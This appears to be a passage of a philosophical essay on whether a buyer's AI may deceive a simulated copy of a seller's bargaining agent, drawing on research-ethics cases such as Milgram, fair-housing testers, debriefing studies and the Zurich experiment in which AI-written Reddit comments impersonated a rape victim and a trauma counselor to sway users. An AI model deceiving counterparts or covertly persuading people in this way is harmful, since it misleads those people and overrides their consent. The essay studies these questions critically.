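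In January 2006, reporters at the technology news site CNET quoted an anonymous source on Hewlett-Packard's plans. According to *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in 'pretexting' scandal* (2006), from the press freedom group RCFP, the company's chairwoman suspected a board member and stepped up an investigation already under way. Investigators called telephone companies, impersonating directors and reporters, and obtained those people's phone records. They obtained the records of 12 people, according to Channel Insider's *Dunn, 4 Others Charged in HP Scandal*. The investigation identified the source as George Keyworth, a director. Hewlett-Packard later paid $14.5 million to settle California's civil claims, and most of the money went into a fund for investigating privacy violations.

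The investigators lied to telephone company employees, but it was the customers who lost their privacy, so the deception and the loss fell on different parties, as they do with the copy and the seller. It didn't occur to Whitfield that this made things better. He said there was "nothing objectionable on its face" about looking for the source of a leak, but that the methods were unacceptable. He also imagined an executive whose staff brought him the last 300 calls of a competitor's chief executive. He said alarm bells would go off, and asked why the records in this case should be any different. He evidently expected everyone to see that spying on a rival was wrong, but he thought the investigators' conduct was wrong even if they weren't pursuing a rival.

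US law takes a similar approach. The *Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006* (U.S. Congress, 2007) makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to knowingly and intentionally obtain confidential phone records by making false statements to a phone company's employee or customer. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone used the records against the customer, but someone who knows that the information may be used to commit a violent crime faces up to five more years.

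An older prohibition, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers lying to obtain a bank customer's information. It has exceptions for law enforcement agencies carrying out their duties, insurers investigating fraud as state law allows, and licensed private investigators who need the information to collect overdue child support and have a court's authorization. Other laws may still forbid a deception that falls under one of these exceptions.

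All three exceptions allow someone to use the information against the person it concerns. A parent who has hidden a bank account may have to pay what he owes, and a dishonest claimant may lose an insurance payment. Collecting one family's child support doesn't produce generalizable knowledge either. That exception is reasonable because the parent owes the money, whereas the seller in the bargaining example owes the buyer nothing.

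### Deceiving landlords

Fair-housing testers use deception against the people they deceive more openly than anyone else in these examples. A tester pretends to be looking for a home to find out whether a landlord discriminates. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a nonprofit near Richmond, Virginia, had employed a Black tester, Coleman, and a white tester, Willis. According to their complaint, the owner of an apartment complex told Coleman that nothing was available and told Willis that there were vacancies.

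The owner argued that the testers had no right to sue. The Court held unanimously that the Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing. A tester who is illegally lied to can therefore be injured even if she expected the lie and never meant to rent. Willis had no such claim because he was told the truth, and Coleman filed her claim as a tester too late. In deciding who may sue, the Court didn't examine whether it is right to deceive a landlord.

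That decision may not be secure. Cole (2022), in *A Standoff*, argues that it conflicts with *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a later Supreme Court ruling on what counts as an injury. The Court could have addressed the conflict in a case about a disability-rights tester, but it dismissed that case as moot in December 2023.

Testers have a stake in the landlord losing. The plaintiffs in *Havens* had agreed to accept $400 each if they won, and an organization that fights discrimination has reason to be pleased when it catches someone. But an honest landlord loses only a few minutes. The test seriously harms only a landlord who discriminates, and he loses the freedom to do something the law already prohibited. The public benefit also depends on using the result against him, since he is unlikely to stop if the testers keep it to themselves. Private groups do much of this work. According to a congressional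 letter published by the Office of Rep. Al Green (2026), local fair housing organizations handle more than 74 percent of US housing discrimination complaints.

Alice's simulation resembles a housing test, because an honest Bobble gains from it and only a cheating one loses. But the sellers who lose from the first buyer's simulation are those who would have accepted less, and there is nothing wrong with that.

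### Whether the seller's loss is a separate wrong

One might think that the problem is the lack of public benefit, and that the seller's loss doesn't add another. Testers use their results against people and seem justified because the public gains. The buyer also uses her results against someone, but she doesn't meet the social value requirement. On this view, using knowledge against the person it concerns merely tends to accompany private motives.

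The missing public benefit is a separate problem from using the knowledge against the seller. The first buyer could run the simulation out of curiosity, learn that the seller would accept $60,000, and offer $80,000 anyway. The public would still gain nothing, so if the missing public benefit were the whole problem, her conduct would be as bad as in the original example. But the seller would get $20,000 more than in that example, and he could no longer object that she used what she learned against him.

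Suppose the buyer publishes her results and economists learn a great deal from them. They learn just as much whether she pays the seller $60,000 or $80,000. So the public benefit may help justify running the simulation, but it can't justify taking the $20,000.

The best reply is that the seller never had a right to $80,000. If the buyer had offered $60,000 on a hunch and he had accepted, few people would think she wronged him. It is hard to see why knowing that he would accept makes it wrong to pay him the same amount. Some people object to this kind of knowledge in itself. Smith (2026), in *National Fair Housing Alliance and The Leadership Conference Lead Coalition of 27*, reports that 27 organizations have asked the US Federal Trade Commission to ban "surveillance pricing", in which companies use what they know about people to decide what to charge them. Companies can do this without a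 deceptive test. But people who haggle generally accept that the other side will use whatever it can honestly find out.

The reply refutes the claim that a low offer is wrong in itself, but it doesn't excuse a low offer based on a lie. A card player may win with a lucky guess, but if she learned her opponent's hand by tricking his partner, she should give the money back. The seller's loss is a separate defect. It makes a deception worse if nothing else justifies it, and how much worse doesn't depend on whether the public learned anything.

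A buyer could remove this defect by promising never to pay less than she would have offered without the simulation. The second buyer could keep this promise and still gain her $5,000, because she would have offered $60,000 anyway and uses the simulation only to find out when to offer more. The first buyer would have to pay $80,000 whatever the copy did, so she would have no reason to run it.

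## Whether anyone could authorize the deception

If a buyer promised never to pay less than she would have offered anyway, the seller would lose nothing, but the buyer's AI would still have lied to the copy without asking permission. Some scientists who need to deceive people ask them beforehand whether they agree to be deceived, but it isn't obvious whom to ask when the one being deceived is a copy.

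### Agreeing to be misled

Miller and colleagues propose a consent form for authorized deception, in which investigators disclose that they have deliberately misdescribed parts of the study because they could not get valid results otherwise. The form also states that an independent ethics committee has found it accurate about the major risks and benefits, and that the investigator will explain the misdescribed parts at the end. Someone who signs it doesn't know what the deception is, but has the committee's assurance that it hides no major risk.

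The three authors say that this is compatible with the spirit of informed consent, though it falls short of fully informed consent. They also want the consent form to be blunt. Researchers studying the stimulant dexamfetamine warned participants that some information "may be inaccurate". The three authors consider that an understatement, because the design required lying to two of the four groups. If franker forms put volunteers off, they argue, that would show people don't want to be deceived, and would cast doubt on deceiving them without asking.

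US regulations exempt some harmless behavioral studies from the usual committee review. The examples in the rule, which Oregon State University's *Benign Behavioral Interventions* reproduces, include playing an online game and dividing a small amount of cash with another person. A study that misleads people about its nature or purposes is exempt only if they agreed in advance, knowing that they would be "unaware of or misled" about them. An official advisory committee, SACHRP, explained in its *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) that review adds little when the risk is low and prior agreement respects the subject's autonomy. An economist could probably mislead volunteers in a small bargaining game on these terms. Without their agreement, she would lose the exemption and have to persuade a review committee.

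Researchers have asked for this kind of agreement in some recent experiments with AI. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that sometimes argued for the wrong answer. The consent form said that the study required some deception. Despite this warning, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48 percent of the time when they never learned the right answers. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes a milder warning that information in the study might not be accurate.

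Um thinks the form that Miller and Wendler propose is too "global", because a person who agrees to deception in the abstract knows very little about what she is accepting. He suggests *domain specification*, in which researchers say what the deception may concern without saying what it is. In a placebo study, they could tell subjects that any false information will concern only how effective the pills are. He compares this to poker, where players accept that others will mislead them about their cards, so a bluff isn't dishonest, but they haven't agreed to play against someone who hides an extra card.

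Domain specification wouldn't help the buyer, because the only domain her AI could name is whether the negotiation is real, and naming it would reveal the lie.

### What most people would accept

The buyer might skip the question and argue that hardly any agent would mind a few minutes of polite haggling. Wendler and Miller once proposed a similar idea in research ethics, that committees allow deception only about matters that would not affect people's willingness to take part. A committee can usually judge this only by asking how a reasonable person would react.

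Um objects that a subject hasn't agreed just because a reasonable person probably would. He imagines a subject who hates pink and would have stayed away had she known the laboratory walls were pink. A researcher who never thought to mention the walls has not been dishonest. But if the researcher deceives her about them on the assumption that no sensible person would care, he has made her decision for her. She doesn't need a good reason to refuse, since taking part is up to her.

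Um goes further and argues that the deception may wrong her even if she would have agreed to it. Someone can have a right not to be deceived about her bank balance even if she has no plans for the money. This is a demanding view, and one might object that doctors treat unconscious patients based on what they would probably want. But the doctor acts for the patient's benefit and has nobody to ask, whereas the buyer's AI acts for the buyer and doesn't ask because the answer would be inconvenient.

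In *Justifying Deception in Social Science Research* (1999), Clarke looks for a way to let a subject decide whether to take part without telling her about the lie. People eat food whose ingredients they don't understand because they trust the agency that regulates it. Similarly, Clarke suggests that someone invited to join an experiment could send a trusted relative, whom he calls Aunt Mabel, to hear the whole truth from the researchers. If Aunt Mabel knows the subject well, has her interests at heart and recommends taking part, the subject can rationally agree. Clarke calls this *indirect consent*.

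Most people have no Aunt Mabel to send, so Clarke proposes that institutions give the advice. An ethics committee can't know each volunteer, but it could say that a study is suitable for most people and unsuitable for certain personality types. The subject would still make the choice, which committees now often make for her. The method doesn't work for people who don't know they are being studied, and Clarke concludes that researchers should move such studies into the laboratory or abandon them. The buyer's run belongs with the studies he would abandon, unless somebody asks the copy or asked the original before the copying.

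### The seller's permission

The seller owns the agent, and his permission would settle his own complaints about the price and about a right not to be simulated. But if the copy can be wronged, it is more than his property, and owning the agent doesn't entitle him to consent for the copy, just as an employer can't volunteer his secretary for an experiment. Parents decide for small children, but we expect them to decide for the child's sake, and a seller who let the buyer run copies for a fee would be deciding for his own benefit.

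He would make a poor Aunt Mabel for the same reason. He or the agent's developer may know better than anyone how the agent reacts to pressure, but both have money at stake.

His permission may still be necessary. The bioethicist Samia Hurst points out in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that researchers who want to do a study in a school ask the administration first, which she treats as separate from asking the participants. The school protects a place the researchers want to use, but its permission doesn't replace anyone's consent.

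### A permission the copy remembers

Suppose instead that before copying the seller's agent, the buyer asks it for permission to run copies that will mistake a simulated encounter for a real one, and the agent agrees. The copy remembers agreeing. Whether the permission still holds depends partly on what the copy is.

A patient who signs a form on Monday has consented to Friday's operation. On one common view, shared memories, character and plans connect the patient on Friday to the one who signed. The copy and the original both inherit these from the agent that agreed, so it is hard to see why only the original should count as having agreed.

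Memory alone can't establish consent, though. If a scientist planted in a stranger's mind the memory of signing a form, the stranger would not have consented to anything. The copy has a stronger case for having consented, because its memory is of a real agreement and came from the agent that made it. But if every run creates a new individual, the agent agreed to something that would happen to somebody else. It could then collect a fee for the permission while the copy was the one deceived. The permission deserves more weight if the agent believed, when giving it, that it might wake up as the copy.

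Research subjects also normally have the right to withdraw at any time, but the copy can't use this right because it doesn't know it is in a study. *Honour Among Thieves*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, describes a similar difficulty, in which a rich man called Tex announces that he is going to play poker and get drunk. The article argues that once he is drunk, his opponents can't treat his continued play as consensual, even though he chose to drink, because he can no longer judge whether to stop.

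The permission creates a practical problem for the buyer, because an agent that remembers agreeing to simulations will wonder whether it is in one, and a 5 percent suspicion is enough to make it refuse $61,000. To keep suspicion below that level, sellers' agents would have to receive more than 19 real offers of $61,000 for every simulated one. A buyer who values the good at $110,000 can't reach that ratio on her own, since she makes a low offer only after a copy has accepted it. The additional real offers would have to come from other buyers, such as the one who values the good at $90,000 and would offer $61,000 without simulating anybody. The agent would also have to be unable to tell the buyers apart.

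The buyer could also ask that the copy start without any memory of the agreement. This request makes some sense, since a forgotten signature still binds the person who gave it, and patients accept sedatives that they know will leave a gap in their memory. An agent that agreed to the copying, the forgetting and the deception, and expected that it might be the one deceived, would have authorized the run about as fully as anyone could. The prediction would also be accurate, because the original would remember the agreement, know from that memory that it was not the copy, and accept $61,000, just as the copy did.

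The agent has little reason to agree. Suppose the buyer who values the good at $110,000 asks before the agent knows its reservation price, when the two prices are equally likely. On average, the simulation will cost the seller as much as it earns the buyer, so no payment for permission could leave both sides better off. If she asks after the agent knows the price, an agent with the higher reservation price loses nothing by agreeing, so a refusal suggests that the price is the lower one. The buyer who values the good at $90,000, however, gains at no cost to the seller, so she can share some of her gain in return for permission. A rule requiring the agent's agreement before the price is known would therefore tend to stop the simulations that merely take money from sellers.

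### Asking the copy

Nobody can consent to being created, because they don't exist beforehand to be asked. If making a copy required its consent, nobody could make one, and by the same standard nobody could have children. Some would say copying is different because it is a deliberate experiment, and that a copy that would have refused has a complaint no later apology can resolve.

But the puzzle is about creating the copy and doesn't excuse deceiving it. The copy already exists when the predictor makes its first false offer, so the predictor could first start the copy, explain the plan and ask for its consent. That consent might not be free, since a copy that expects to be deleted if it refuses may agree only because it wants to go on existing. The predictor would have to promise that the copy would lose nothing by refusing.

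A copy that has heard the plan can't be deceived afterwards, so the predictor would need two. It could save the agent's state, start one copy and ask it for permission. If that copy agreed, the predictor would start another from the saved state and deceive it without asking. Human researchers can't do this. Committees guess how a reasonable person would react, while the predictor would have the answer of an agent identical to its subject until the question was asked.

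Um's objection still applies, because the predictor deceives a different copy from the one that agreed. Clarke rejects a human version of the idea, called "anticipated consent", in which people with similar preferences decide on the subject's behalf. His practical complaint is that they will misjudge unusual subjects, but this is a much weaker objection when the one deciding is identical to the subject. His other complaint, that autonomy means being the author of one's own decisions rather than having one's preferences satisfied, remains. The procedure seems most useful as a veto, since the predictor has no excuse for deceiving the second copy if the first refuses. The first copy's agreement makes the deception easier to defend, but the second copy still hasn't authorized it.

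### Bargaining as a game

The buyer might do better to argue that she needs no special permission because everybody who haggles accepts some deception. A seller who calls $80,000 his minimum when he would take $60,000 has said something false, but few buyers would feel wronged if they found out.

Albert Carr gave the best-known defense of this attitude in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. Lee, in *The Poker Analogy (Carr)*, reduces the argument to two premises, that bluffing is permissible in poker and that running a business is like playing poker. According to a teaching outline, *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, Carr also claims that many businesspeople accept such practices as permissible and that those who avoid them put themselves at a serious disadvantage. In *A Critique of “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, Kirkpatrick (2002) reports Carr's thesis that business ethics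 is essentially the ethics of a game.

An obvious objection to Carr's poker analogy is that customers and employees never agreed to play. They may not know the rules, and it is easier to give up poker than to give up earning a living. The Theology of Work Project, which also criticizes Carr, observes that bluffing seems acceptable because we assume everyone knows it may occur. Professionals haggling over a price meet this condition about as well as anyone in business does. It is reasonable to accept Carr's argument in their case, and to let the buyer's AI tell the original that it can't possibly pay more than $60,000.

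Even in poker, bluffing has limits. The Philosophers' Magazine describes a hand in which one player bet all his chips on almost nothing. His opponent, who held four twos, matched the bet. The first player then falsely announced that he had four aces, and the opponent threw away the winning cards in disgust. No formal rule forbade the lie, but the article argues that it was wrong because players understand that deception ends when someone calls the last bet. Boxers likewise agree to be hit only during rounds.

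What players have accepted therefore depends on their shared understanding, and it is hard to find a shared understanding that covers the copy. A bluff about the buyer's limit is a move in a negotiation, but the copy is deceived about whether there is a negotiation at all. A closer comparison would be a poker player who hires actors, stages a fake tournament and invites a rival to it to learn how the rival behaves with a strong hand. The rival could hardly object to the bluffs, but he could object that he was playing for a prize that did not exist while his opponent studied him. People put up with bluffing partly because they can bluff back and might win. The copy can bluff back, but it cannot win anything for its principal.

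Customs can change. If an online marketplace announced that buyers may simulate sellers' agents, sellers who used the marketplace would have accepted the practice, and perhaps their agents would have too. But every simulated copy of an agent would then know the rule, which would make most of the buyers' predictions unreliable unless simulated offers stayed rare.

Society could also license some group to deceive people without asking each of them, as it lets the police require a driver to take an alcohol test. Clarke doubts the claim that social scientists have such a license, because the public has never broadly accepted their deceptions and they receive no specific training in using such a power responsibly. A company that wants a lower price has a weaker claim to such a license than social scientists do.

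### Someone without a stake

When subjects can't agree to the details of a deception, research ethics relies on an independent committee to check the researcher's reasons. Clarke wants this check because most of the benefits of a deceptive study go to researchers and to science, while the people deceived bear almost all of the burdens, and because people tend to overestimate the importance of their own work. The buyer's AI, however, decides for itself whether its deception is justified.

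An experiment on Reddit shows how much an independent committee can achieve. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments in r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The Decoder, a technology news site, counted 1,783 comments. Hurst's interviewer reports that the AI was three to six times more successful than humans at changing people's minds. Neither the users nor the forum's moderators knew about the study. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' post quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers said in their defense that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject mattered greatly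 to society.

The university's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences considered the plan in April 2024 as one of four proposed studies and called it "exceptionally challenging", according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. It advised the researchers to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with Reddit's rules, which they then broke. The university told 404 Media that the committee's decisions are "not legally binding" (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The university also says that the lead researcher left in September and started the experiment only afterwards, so responsibility lies with the researchers.

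The committee had noticed the two main problems months before the first comment appeared, but it had no power to stop the study. The moderators could at least complain to it, and the principal investigator received a formal warning. But the university told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. The researchers later apologized, and the university told Research Live that they had decided "of their own accord" not to publish (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

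A stronger committee might still have missed the worst of the deception. Hurst says she would have required the moderators' authorization and a debriefing of the users. She thinks the fake trauma therapist would probably have kept the study from qualifying as low-risk, because people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. But she admits she might not have foreseen it, since a committee reviews a plan and the AI wrote the comments later. The researchers say they checked every comment for harm, so the only people doing that check wanted the study to succeed.

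A later experiment casts some doubt on whether the secrecy was necessary. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot built for the study. For some of them, it quietly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. So scientists can study hidden AI persuasion in people who have signed up to use a research platform. The comparison isn't exact, because these people knew they were talking to a chatbot and the Reddit users did not.

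Simulation could allow stricter review than the experiment on Reddit did. Instead of giving buyers his agent's code, a seller could release it only to a host company that runs copies for them and rejects runs that are harsh or unnecessary. Unlike the Zurich committee, the host could prevent a run by refusing to start it. It could also read every message before the copy received it. The buyer's AI would no longer be the only judge of its own reasons, though the host's approval would not amount to the copy's consent. The strictness of the review would depend heavily on who paid the host, since a company that charges buyers for each run loses money when it rejects one.

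## What debriefing does and what is left undone without it

A host company could screen every message to the copy, but the copy would still end its run believing that it had made a sale. Human subjects normally learn the truth afterwards, in a debriefing. According to a 2013 article by Sommers and Miller, which Um quotes, debriefing is meant to correct the subject's false beliefs, relieve her distress, make the researchers justify the deception to her, and let her withdraw her data, which gives back some of the control she lost.

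Hamilton College's *Debriefing Procedure* describes how social psychologists should debrief a subject. The experimenter gently asks whether the subject suspected anything, gradually explains the deception, and then describes the study's true purpose. This requires a conversation, so the subject must still be available to talk.

US federal rules require less debriefing than the APA's code for psychologists. Researchers must give deceived subjects further information only when this is "appropriate", and *Deceiving Without Debriefing* (2013), a commentary in the American Journal of Bioethics, notes that the rules can permit deception with no debriefing. A buyer whose AI never debriefs the copy could therefore cite the federal rules, but not the APA's code.

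### Milgram's obedience experiment

*When a Negative Experience Sticks With You* (Miketta and Friese, 2024) reports that psychologists commonly justify potentially harmful experiments by debriefing people afterwards, a practice that goes back to Stanley Milgram's defense of his obedience studies.

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment on 40 men from the New Haven area who came to Yale for what they thought was a study of memory. Each met a likable accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would teach and who would learn, but both slips said "Teacher". The experimenter strapped the accountant into a chair in the next room and seated the subject at a machine with 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts. The subject received a real 45-volt shock as a sample. He then had to shock the accountant for each wrong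 answer, moving up one switch every time, but these shocks were fake.

At 300 volts the accountant pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, then fell silent. The experimenter told the subject to count silence as a wrong answer. If the subject was reluctant, the experimenter gave up to four set replies, ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on". Milgram had asked 14 psychology students how many people would continue to 450 volts, and their average guess was about one in a hundred. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 subjects did, and nobody stopped before 300 volts.

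Many of Milgram's subjects found the experiment extremely stressful. They sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their fingernails into their skin. Fourteen laughed nervously, and three had uncontrollable fits, one so violent that the experimenter had to stop the session. An observer watched a confident businessman turn within 20 minutes into a "twitching, stuttering wreck" who still obeyed to the end. Milgram wrote, under the heading "Interview and dehoax", that his team arranged a friendly reconciliation between the subject and the victim and tried to reduce any remaining tension, so that the subject would leave in a state of well-being.

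The psychologist Diana Baumrind attacked the study in 1964. According to Herrera, she charged that it exposed people to an unwelcome side of themselves, an effect she called "inflicted insight". She also doubted the study's value. Truthdig's *Beyond the Shock Machine* reports her argument that the subjects' guilt and conflict showed how little they resembled SS men, who were likely to think their victims subhuman and their cause a great one.

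Milgram answered with a survey of his subjects. Four-fifths thought that scientists should do more experiments of this sort, and 74 percent said they had learned something of personal importance. Herrera largely sides with him, arguing that the deception can't have caused the harm. Subjects felt ashamed because they thought they had hurt someone, but they had hurt nobody.

This is unconvincing as an account of what happened in the laboratory, where the men sweated and trembled because they falsely believed they were hurting someone. It is more plausible as an account of what came later. A subject who learns that the shocks were fake still knows that he was willing to give them. Debriefing can't remove that knowledge, and may make it more painful, because he learns that the scientists were studying his obedience.

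### What Milgram's subjects heard afterwards

Milgram's defense assumed that subjects learned the truth before they went home. *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* (Russell, 2024) draws on research in Milgram's archive, much of it by the writer Gina Perry, which shows that most did not. In the first 18 versions of the experiment, which involved about 600 people, subjects were usually told that the machine's labels were meant for mice and small rats, so the learner had been in less pain than he seemed. Subjects who were told this left believing they had given a man real electric shocks. Milgram feared that if they knew the truth, word would get around New Haven and spoil the later sessions.

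For most of Milgram's subjects, the immediate debriefing did not reveal that there had been no shocks, as his former research assistant Alan Elms confirmed to Perry. One subject told the researchers he had spent the night in a cold sweat, with nightmares that he might have killed the man in the chair. Another checked the newspaper's death notices. Brannigan (2013), in *Stanley Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*, a review of Perry's findings, says Milgram mailed subjects a fuller explanation a year later. However, Elms told the Yale Daily News that the experiment was ethically sound and that Milgram was among the first to include a debriefing.

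Russell points out that Milgram later stopped using the word "dehoax" in his writing. In his 1974 book, Milgram says only that every subject was told that the victim "had not received dangerous electric shocks", which is consistent with the story about rats.

Brannigan cautions that the evidence about lasting distress is anecdotal. Perry had recordings of only 140 of the 780 subjects, and Milgram's team invited 120 to see a psychiatrist, but only 32 came. So nobody can say how many people suffered badly or for how long. The evidence about what most subjects were told afterward is much stronger. Milgram's survey doesn't refute that evidence, because people can later be glad they took part in a study even if they went home thinking they might have killed someone.

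### Whether the truth relieves distress

Even a prompt and honest debriefing may not make people feel better. Miketta and Friese tested this with Cyberball, a computer game in which the subject tosses a ball with two other players who don't exist. In one version, the program throws the subject the ball a third of the time. In the other, it throws her the ball twice at the start and then never again. The game lasts about four minutes, and being left out reliably lowers people's mood.

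The researchers ran two experiments, with 85 and 92 students. They used the kind of debriefing that earlier work suggested was most effective, which reveals that the whole situation was invented as well as that the feedback was false. Students read that there had been no other players, that a script had controlled the game, and that chance had decided whether they would be excluded, and they had to confirm that they understood. Half of them filled in the mood questionnaire before reading the debriefing and half afterwards.

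Across both experiments, students the game had excluded reported less positive mood than the others by 0.65 standard deviations, whether or not they had read the debriefing yet. They also reported more negative mood, by 0.77 standard deviations if they had not read it and 0.67 if they had. Excluded students who had read it felt slightly better than those who hadn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The samples are too small to rule out that the debriefing helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't restore the students' mood.

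In the second experiment, 52 students also answered questions later, typically about 11 hours after leaving. Those who had been excluded in the game remained more preoccupied with the study and more upset by it. The effects were modest, and 40 students didn't reply.

The result makes sense given an earlier finding that the game can hurt people even if they know beforehand that they are playing with a computer. Correcting a false belief won't remove distress that the belief didn't cause. Debriefing worked better in another study, but that study tested a skill that few people's self-respect depends on. Researchers told participants that they had done badly at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones, then told them that the test was bogus.

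Miketta and Friese suggest adding a step meant to repair the specific harm, such as asking excluded subjects to write about times when others liked and welcomed them. Few researchers seem to check whether their debriefings work. Of 39 Cyberball papers from 2021, 33 gave no details of a debriefing or didn't mention one, and none reported whether debriefing was effective.

If a hard negotiation upsets the copy, the predictor can't assume that saying "none of this was real" will repair the harm. Unlike a psychologist, the predictor can also return the copy to the state it was in before the first offer. This would erase the memory of any distress, but the copy would still have felt it.

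### Answering for a deception

Debriefing may matter even if it comforts nobody. In *Debriefing and Accountability in Deceptive Research*, Miller, Gluck and Wendler (2008) argue that researchers who deceive someone wrong that person and must answer for it, even if the study is justified. They say the researchers should explain the deception and the reason for it, apologize for failing to respect her as a person, and offer to remove her data. In a reply, *Moral accountability and debriefing*, Benham (2008) denies that researchers usually owe an apology. He thinks debriefing can further define the relationship between researcher and subject even if the researcher feels no remorse.

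Um objects to the apology for a different reason. He doubts that it is sincere, because someone who plans a lie and its apology together would do the same again whenever a study required it. He thinks thanking the subject is no better, since a thief can't properly thank his victim for a contribution. After a debriefing, the subject can understand, forgive or put up with the deception, but she can no longer consent to it or decline.

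Um is right that no debriefing can give her back that choice, but his argument about sincerity seems too strong. An ambulance driver who blocks someone's driveway may be sincerely sorry for the trouble and still intend to do it again tomorrow. By apologizing, the driver acknowledges that the other person had a claim and that something outweighed it. A researcher can apologize in the same spirit if the study was important enough.

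The buyer's AI would struggle to debrief the copy, because it would have to give its reason for the deception. The investigators in the asthma study could tell a patient that they had misled him to learn how suggestion affects breathing, and he might well think that worthwhile. The buyer's AI would have to tell the copy, "I misled you so that my buyer could pay your principal $20,000 less." The copy has been working for that principal throughout the run, so this explanation could upset it more than the deception did. The buyer who values the good at $90,000 has a better reason to offer, since her simulation leaves no seller worse off.

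### Taking back the price

When a patient withdraws from the asthma study, the investigators delete that patient's measurements and keep everyone else's. The copy's answer is the entire result, so withdrawing it would leave nothing. Software can at least delete a price completely, but a person who has heard it can't choose to forget it.

But deleting the number may not be enough. Suppose the predictor tells the copy everything and offers to erase the result. A copy that has agreed to $60,000 will accept the offer, because its principal stands to lose $20,000. A copy that refused $60,000 and agreed to $80,000 has no reason to, because the buyer, who values the good at $110,000, would have offered $80,000 without a simulation. Accepting therefore reveals that the reservation price is $60,000, and erasing the record achieves nothing if the buyer's AI remembers that the copy accepted.

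The withdrawal would be real only if the AI then behaved as it would have without the run. This buyer would then pay $80,000 to either kind of seller and earn no more than she would have without simulating anyone. The right to withdraw works much like a promise never to pay less because of the simulation, except that the copy chooses whether to withdraw. The buyer who values the good at $90,000 would again lose nothing, because neither kind of copy has a reason to withdraw.

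Once the sale has gone through, withdrawing the data could only mean paying the seller the difference.

### When researchers may say nothing

Sommers and Miller argue that researchers may omit debriefing only if it is impracticable, the deception is innocuous, and no reasonable person would object to having been involved. A psychologist who drops a glove in the street to see who picks it up could probably meet all three conditions. Neither Milgram's fear that subjects would talk nor the worry that the truth will upset people is enough by itself to justify omitting debriefing.

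Debriefing the copy is practical. *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* describes an obstacle in online studies, where subjects can close the browser halfway through and miss both the debriefing and the chance to withdraw their data. In the buyer's case, the predictor decides when the run ends and could easily let it continue for another minute. Milgram's problem doesn't arise either, because a sealed copy has no connection to anything outside the simulation and so can't warn other agents.

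It is less clear whether the deception is innocuous. Two civil offers are mild treatment, but the copy is wrong about whether its work will earn anything and whether it will exist in an hour, which are more serious errors than being wrong about who dropped a glove. If ending the run harms the copy, a deception that hides the ending isn't innocuous.

A reasonable agent would also object to being involved, at least when the buyer values the good at $110,000, because its job is to get the seller a good price and the run uses it to get him a bad one. It might not mind helping the other buyer, but her AI couldn't omit debriefing either, because it would still be practicable.

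Telling the seller the truth is much riskier for the buyer than telling the copy, which can do nothing about what it hears. If the buyer tells the seller before the sale, he can change his agent's instructions or look for another buyer, and the advantage may be gone. If the buyer waits until afterwards, the seller may demand his money back and warn other sellers, just as Milgram's subjects could have warned others in New Haven.

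Telling only the copy the truth leaves much of debriefing undone. Only the copy has a false belief to correct and distress to relieve, but the seller lost the money, so the buyer should answer to him too, and any refund would go to him. The buyer would therefore need to talk to both, whereas one conversation is enough for an ordinary research subject, who is both the person deceived and the person who bears the consequences.

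### Telling a copy that it is about to end

Debriefing could still be bad for the copy, because it would be told that it is a simulation, that the sale never happened, and that the run is about to stop.

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) provide some indirect evidence about how a language model might react. They looked in 25 models for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to pain and is distinct from the patterns for fear and other negative emotions. They then measured these patterns in conversations that were hostile, neutral or about a user's troubles. Threats to shut the model down raised the fear pattern to 0.70 standard deviations above the average conversation, but the pain pattern to only 0.23. The pain pattern was strongest, at 0.85, when the user gaslighted the model (tried to make it doubt its own perceptions). Messages of praise, compassion or reassurance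 scored close to zero.

These patterns don't show that the models feel anything, and the three researchers leave open whose pain the pattern represents. But if the patterns do indicate something like distress, a blunt debriefing looks risky, because the copy would hear both a shutdown threat and a denial of everything it took to be true. The denial would be accurate, but the copy would have only the word of an agent that had just admitted lying to it. Russell notes that Milgram failed to foresee a similar problem with his participants, who might not believe his explanation after just being deceived. The predictor could offer proof, for instance by changing the copy's surroundings in a way that would be impossible in a real marketplace.

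Tagliabue and colleagues did not debrief the models they studied. They write that models, unlike human participants, "can't meaningfully be debriefed after an experiment". Debriefing them would have meant restarting conversations and exposing new instances of a model to the same potentially harmful material, only to give explanations "whose benefits are uncertain".

The point about restarting is a good reason in the researchers' case but a poor one for the buyer, whose AI doesn't need to restart anything because the copy is still running when it accepts the price. Even for language models, the argument depends on what counts as an individual. If each conversation is a distinct individual, adding a message to an old conversation explains the deception to the one the researchers deceived, without making a new instance suffer.

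A better reason not to tell the copy is that the truth may not benefit it. Um holds that people have a basic interest in being in touch with reality, but a patient who learns that she is dying can also settle her affairs and say goodbye, while a copy with ten seconds left can only be frightened.

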